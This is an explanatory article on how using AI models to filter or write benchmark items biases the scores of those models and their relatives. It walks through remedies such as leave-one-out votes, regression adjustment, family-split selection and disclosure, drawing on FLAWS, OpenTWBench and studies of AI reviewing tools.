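Zubeldia and colleagues measured false alarms by also giving each system copies of the papers without planted errors. Those papers could still have mistakes of their own, so AI judges and automatic checks were used to decide which complaints were clearly false. On the machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found the most planted errors, 81 percent, but 13 percent of its complaints about the unaltered copies were false. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, found 77 percent of the errors, and only 4 percent of its complaints about the unaltered copies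 were false. The difference in detection could be due to chance. Complaints about mathematics were the least reliable. Among the stronger systems, 30 percent of these complaints were false in astrophysics and 67 percent in machine learning.

Users of these systems notice the false alarms. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) found that the best configuration of OpenAIReview, an open-source reviewing tool, caught 71.6 percent of the errors they had planted. They also released the tool publicly and collected feedback on 1,360 reviews. Users liked 1.44 comments for every one they disliked, but when they gave a reason for a dislike, it was usually that the comment was wrong or trivial.

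## How can builders measure and reduce the bias?

The simplest way to prevent a model's own filtering from affecting its score is to exclude its results on the items it filtered. In *FLAWS*, five detectors each searched for 713 errors, which gives 3,565 results. For the overall ranking, Xi and colleagues exclude the 713 results in which the same model wrote and searched for the error, 265 from GPT 5 and 448 from Gemini.

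This leaves GPT 5 with results only on Gemini's half of the benchmark, which is easier, and Gemini with results only on GPT 5's half. To make their scores comparable, Xi and colleagues fit a logistic regression with one term for the model that wrote the error and one for the model searching for it:

Pr(found within k passages) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β<sub>0</sub> + γ<sub>writer</sub> + β<sub>detector</sub>))

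They fix β<sub>0</sub> at −3 and set γ to zero for Gemini's errors, so the γ for GPT 5's errors measures how much harder those are. A higher β<sub>detector</sub> means a better detector. With ten passages allowed, γ is −0.49 for GPT 5's errors, and GPT 5's β<sub>detector</sub> is 2.76. On Gemini's errors, the sum is −3 + 2.76 = −0.24, which gives a probability of 44 percent, the rate GPT 5 achieved. On its own errors, adding γ lowers the sum to −0.73, which gives about 32 percent.

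Xi and colleagues fit the regression for every list length from one to ten passages and rank the detectors by their average β:

| Detector | Average β | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 | 2.10 | 1.93 to 2.29 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 1.90 | 1.71 to 2.08 |
| Grok 4 | 1.68 | 1.48 to 1.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.47 | 1.26 to 1.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.41 | 1.01 to 1.84 |

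The raw scores with ten passages put the models in the same order as the regression, but dropping the models' own results changes the gaps between them. GPT 5's odds of finding an error are 2.6 times Gemini's in the raw scores and 3.1 times in the regression.

Reducing the bias this way loses a fifth of the data and rules out any direct comparison between GPT 5 and Gemini, because they are no longer scored on any of the same errors. Their relative positions depend on the results of three outside detectors, which are used to estimate how much harder GPT 5's half is. Gemini's interval is more than twice as wide as any other.

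The regression also assumes that the two halves differ in difficulty by the same amount for every detector. This is roughly true for the three outsiders, whose differences in log odds range from 0.39 to 0.60. But if GPT 5 tends to miss the same errors as Gemini, Gemini's filtering lowers GPT 5's score on Gemini's half, and the regression treats that as lower ability. A similar problem would arise if Xi and colleagues added a second OpenAI model. Their rule would keep its results on GPT 5's half, even if GPT 5's filtering had lowered them. To prevent this, they would have to drop results by model family, which would leave them with less data.

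Richer statistical models can represent such interactions. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) accounts for each model's overall ability and each item's difficulty, then places models and items on a shared map. The closer a model is to an item, the more likely it is to answer correctly. The study used 1,348 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks; five detectors are far too few to fit such a map.

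### Giving the jobs to different models

A builder can also keep the item-writing model's biases out of the filter by filtering with a different model. *C³PO* (2026), a test of models that handle several media at once, does this by having a Qwen model recheck items that another model generated. The Qwen model also rates each accepted item's difficulty from 1 to 10. However, any penalty from filtering now falls on Qwen and related models. The best choice is therefore a capable model that nobody needs to rank, but such models are scarce because the strongest filters are usually the models people most want to compare.

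Other models can do the marking too. In FLAWS, the second judge is the model that wrote the error. Zubeldia and colleagues had judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google vote on every detection, and checked whether judges favoured detectors from their own company. After they adjusted for each judge's general leniency, the judge from the detector's own company credited 1.3 percentage points fewer detections than the other two on the astrophysics papers, and about the same number on the machine-learning papers. Favouritism therefore seems to be a small problem for this kind of matching task, though three judges cost three times as much as one.

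### Removing one vote at a time

A builder who has stored the panel's results can measure the effect of a member's vote without running any models again. For *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,665 multiple-choice questions about everyday life in Taiwan, ran seven models on them and discarded the 969 that all seven answered correctly. They then repeated the selection with six models and scored the seventh on the questions that remained.

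Huang and colleagues compare each left-out model with the average of the others and conclude that the selection hardly biases the scores of mid-ranked models. It is more direct to compare a model's score with and without its own vote. Without Llama-3.3-70B's vote, the filter keeps 1,505 questions, of which Llama answers 796 correctly. Its vote adds 191 questions that only Llama got wrong, so its score falls from 52.9 to 46.9 percent. The published figures allow the same calculation for six of the seven models:

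| Model | Questions kept without its vote | Score without its vote | Score with its vote | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large-675B | 1,679 | 75.4% | 74.6% | 0.8 |
| gemma-4-31B | 1,633 | 61.3% | 59.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1,599 | 56.3% | 53.1% | 3.2 |
| Nemotron-Super-120B | 1,643 | 56.1% | 54.3% | 1.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1,622 | 54.2% | 51.8% | 2.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,505 | 52.9% | 46.9% | 6.0 |

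This rule cannot change the panel members' relative order, because each member loses the same 969 correct answers, but a model outside the panel loses fewer. Qwen3.8-27B, which was not on the panel, was 1.9 points behind gemma-4-31B on all the questions but tied with it on the kept ones. A panel member with Qwen's overall accuracy would have scored about 56 percent on the kept questions. Qwen scored 59, so being off the panel raised its score by about three points. Huang and colleagues nevertheless present the tie with gemma as a sign that the ranking survived.

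A builder can also leave out the votes of a whole model family. Leaving out only Gemma-3's vote does not measure the effect of related models, because gemma-4's vote still counts.

### Larger and more varied panels

A larger panel shrinks the penalty from a member's own vote, but not the penalty from the votes of related models. On Li's random MMLU panels, related models accounted for 2 or 3 percent of the combined penalty with 4 models but nearly 40 percent with 64. A builder who adds models should therefore limit how many come from one family.

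Spreading the seats across families reduces the disadvantage of a family that would otherwise dominate. In Li's comparison, when three of a family's four seats on an eight-model panel went to other families, that family's non-voting models gained 0.66 points. The non-voting models of the families that gained seats lost between 0.05 and 0.26 points in six of the seven comparisons and gained 0.08 in the seventh. The kept sets did not become consistently easier, harder, larger or smaller. Li did not test whether a varied panel gives a more accurate ranking.

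Company names are an imperfect guide to which models share weaknesses, so a builder could run candidate models on a small pilot set and choose a panel whose failures overlap least. Each added model must be run on the whole pool, which for FLAWS would mean 4,329 more searches through full papers.

### Choosing items with half of the owners

Zheng and Yang prevent a model's own results from affecting at all which items it is tested on. They split the companies and people who released the models into two halves. They use the results of one half's models to choose which items to keep, and test the other half's models on those items. Then the halves swap roles.

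Zheng and Yang used the split to pick the items on which model families differed least, rather than the hardest items. Only 2.5 to 4.2 percent of all model pairs from different families changed order. But on four of the five benchmarks, pairs within a point of each other changed order far more often than under random selection. The selection did not use results from the models being ranked, so the own-vote penalty cannot explain these reversals. A lead of less than a point can therefore depend on which items a builder keeps.

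The same split would work for a difficulty filter, with one half of the owners choosing the hard items for the other half. Li points out that the split might not remove the penalty for relatives. Two companies in different halves may have fine-tuned the same Llama model. A builder who knows the model families could split by family instead.

A split also means that the two groups of models take different tests. To rank all the models together, the builder needs either some items that every model answers or some models that take both tests. FLAWS has the latter, since its three outside detectors searched both halves of the benchmark.

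### Keeping a sample from before the filter

Running the filter repeatedly brings the kept set closer to its target rate, because it removes items that the filter model got wrong only by chance. It does not remove the bias and may increase it, because the remaining items reflect the model's consistent weaknesses more closely.

A random sample of candidates taken before filtering is more useful. The builder runs every detector on the sample and reports the scores beside those on the kept set. The comparison shows how much the filter lowered each detector's score and whether it changed their ranking. Experts can also check the sample to estimate how many candidates were invalid before filtering, a number nobody knows for FLAWS.

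For GPT 5's half of FLAWS, testing the five detectors on a sample of 300 of the 9,105 valid errors would take 1,500 searches, on top of the 3,565 in the final test. Each detector's score on the sample would have a margin of error of up to about 6 points. If two detectors disagreed on 30 percent of the errors, the margin for the difference between them would also be about 6 points. The sample would be large enough to reveal a large reversal in the detectors' order, but not to settle the order of Grok 4 and DeepSeek, because Grok 4 needs to lead by only 0.7 points on the discarded errors to be better overall.

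When the pool is small, the builder can keep all of it. Wang, Yu and Zhang could say how much information each of their 14 filters lost because they also analysed the full set of 500 items in each category.

Nguyen and colleagues also used a record of the candidates, in their case to check a model's choices for bias. In their June 2026 benchmark, a program lists the places in a paper where an error could go, and a model chooses among them and writes the errors. The researchers reconstructed the list for all 222 runs of the model and compared its choices with random choice. In 96 runs the model had used every place on the list, so those runs could not show a preference. In the other 126 it favoured longer equations, choosing 44 percent of the longest quarter and 22 percent of the shortest. It also chose equations late in a paper more often than early ones. The order of the candidates in the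 prompt made no difference.

Nguyen and colleagues call this bias modest. Their comparison took little work because it needed no new errors, but it only covers where the errors were placed. Nobody planted errors in the places the model had passed over, so the comparison doesn't show whether errors there would have been easier or harder to find. The researchers also warn that the models that wrote and checked the errors may share biases with the models under test. In that case, the benchmark would contain too many errors of the kind that language models detect.

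### Expert review

He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, planted errors in mostly Chinese financial documents. GPT-4o wrote the errors and then checked whether each suited its context. Five experts verified the remaining errors and chose which to keep. The finished benchmark has 4,123 errors in 973 documents.

Expert review addresses invalid items but not the other biases. GPT-4o wrote the errors and also took the test, where it had the best overall score of the seven general-purpose and two financial models. It may have been the strongest model, or it may have recognised its own errors more easily. The FLAWS rule would have required He and colleagues to have a second model write some of the errors.

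Reviewing the questions that remain after filtering is particularly important, because a mistaken removal is easier to notice than a mistaken inclusion. For a second benchmark, built from Taiwan's national examinations, Huang and colleagues removed 6,113 questions that depended on a missing figure. They checked whether the rule had deleted any questions wrongly and considered the problem solved. After the release, a review of all 148 subjects found another 2,180 unusable questions, most of which also depended on a missing figure.

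Model judges are cheaper than experts but can be too lenient. When Huang and colleagues tried a panel of three, two of the judges approved between 92 and 99 percent of the items, so the third made nearly all the decisions. Builders can first test judges on items with known faults.

### Grading errors instead of discarding them

In their November 2026 audit of AI reviewers, Zubeldia and colleagues ask a model for an error of a given type and severity instead of using a difficulty filter. In mathematics, a subtle error might flip the sign of a minor term, a clear one might delete a term, and a blatant one might add quantities with different units. Each paper has three altered copies, and each copy contains four errors, one of each type. Across the copies, each type appears once at each severity.

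Errors stay in the benchmark regardless of any detector's results, so there is no filter penalty. Easy errors remain too, so builders can see where a weak system starts to fail. However, a subtle change isn't necessarily hard to find. The three strongest systems already caught 57 to 73 percent of the subtle errors, which leaves less room for improvement than FLAWS did when it appeared. The grades are also comparable only within an error type. For example, a subtle error in the general category may be "affect" in place of "effect", which a reviewer might notice but not bother to report.

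Grading does not remove the advantage a model may have on test items it helped write, either. Gemini 3.1 Pro planted the errors in the machine-learning papers and was also one of the models tested.

Builders who have run a filter model can use its results as difficulty labels, as *SciReview* does with its two tiers, and release every item. The filter then has no effect on the overall score, and readers can compare models at each level of difficulty. But the filter model will still look unfairly weak on the items labelled hard, because its failures helped determine which items got that label.

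### What a release should disclose

Li recommends that a benchmark built with model results should state how the selection worked in enough detail for others to reconstruct it. In practice, that means publishing the following:

| Information | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|
| Panel members and their families | Report these models and their relatives separately, or leave them out |
| Threshold and treatment of ties | Tell which borderline items stay |
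| Every member's result on every item | Remove one vote, or a family's votes, and select the items again |
| Discarded items | Run new detectors on them and estimate scores for the whole pool |
| Whether the scored answers also voted | Know whether the direction of the own-vote penalty is certain |

How a filter handles ties can affect many items when the panel of models is small. If exactly four of eight models solve an item, the BigCodeBench-Hard rule discards it but the MMLU-Pro rule keeps it.

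If a member's scored answers were not the ones counted as votes, its own vote could lower or raise its score, so the builder has to measure the effect.

Huang and colleagues publish much of this. They list the panel, the rule and the date they fixed both, give difficulty data for each question, and mark gpt-oss-120b on their leaderboard because it both wrote questions and voted. The date mattered because within six weeks, 22 of the 108 models on the leaderboard had scored above the best panel member, and the top score was 91.6 percent.

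Li lacked the panel's votes for MMLU-Pro and so could not separate the filter's effect from that of the later human review. Publishing such votes would take very little effort, since those for the search in FLAWS would fit in a table with 4,329 rows. Discarded items need more care because developers could train on them, but a builder can keep some private and test new models on those when asked.
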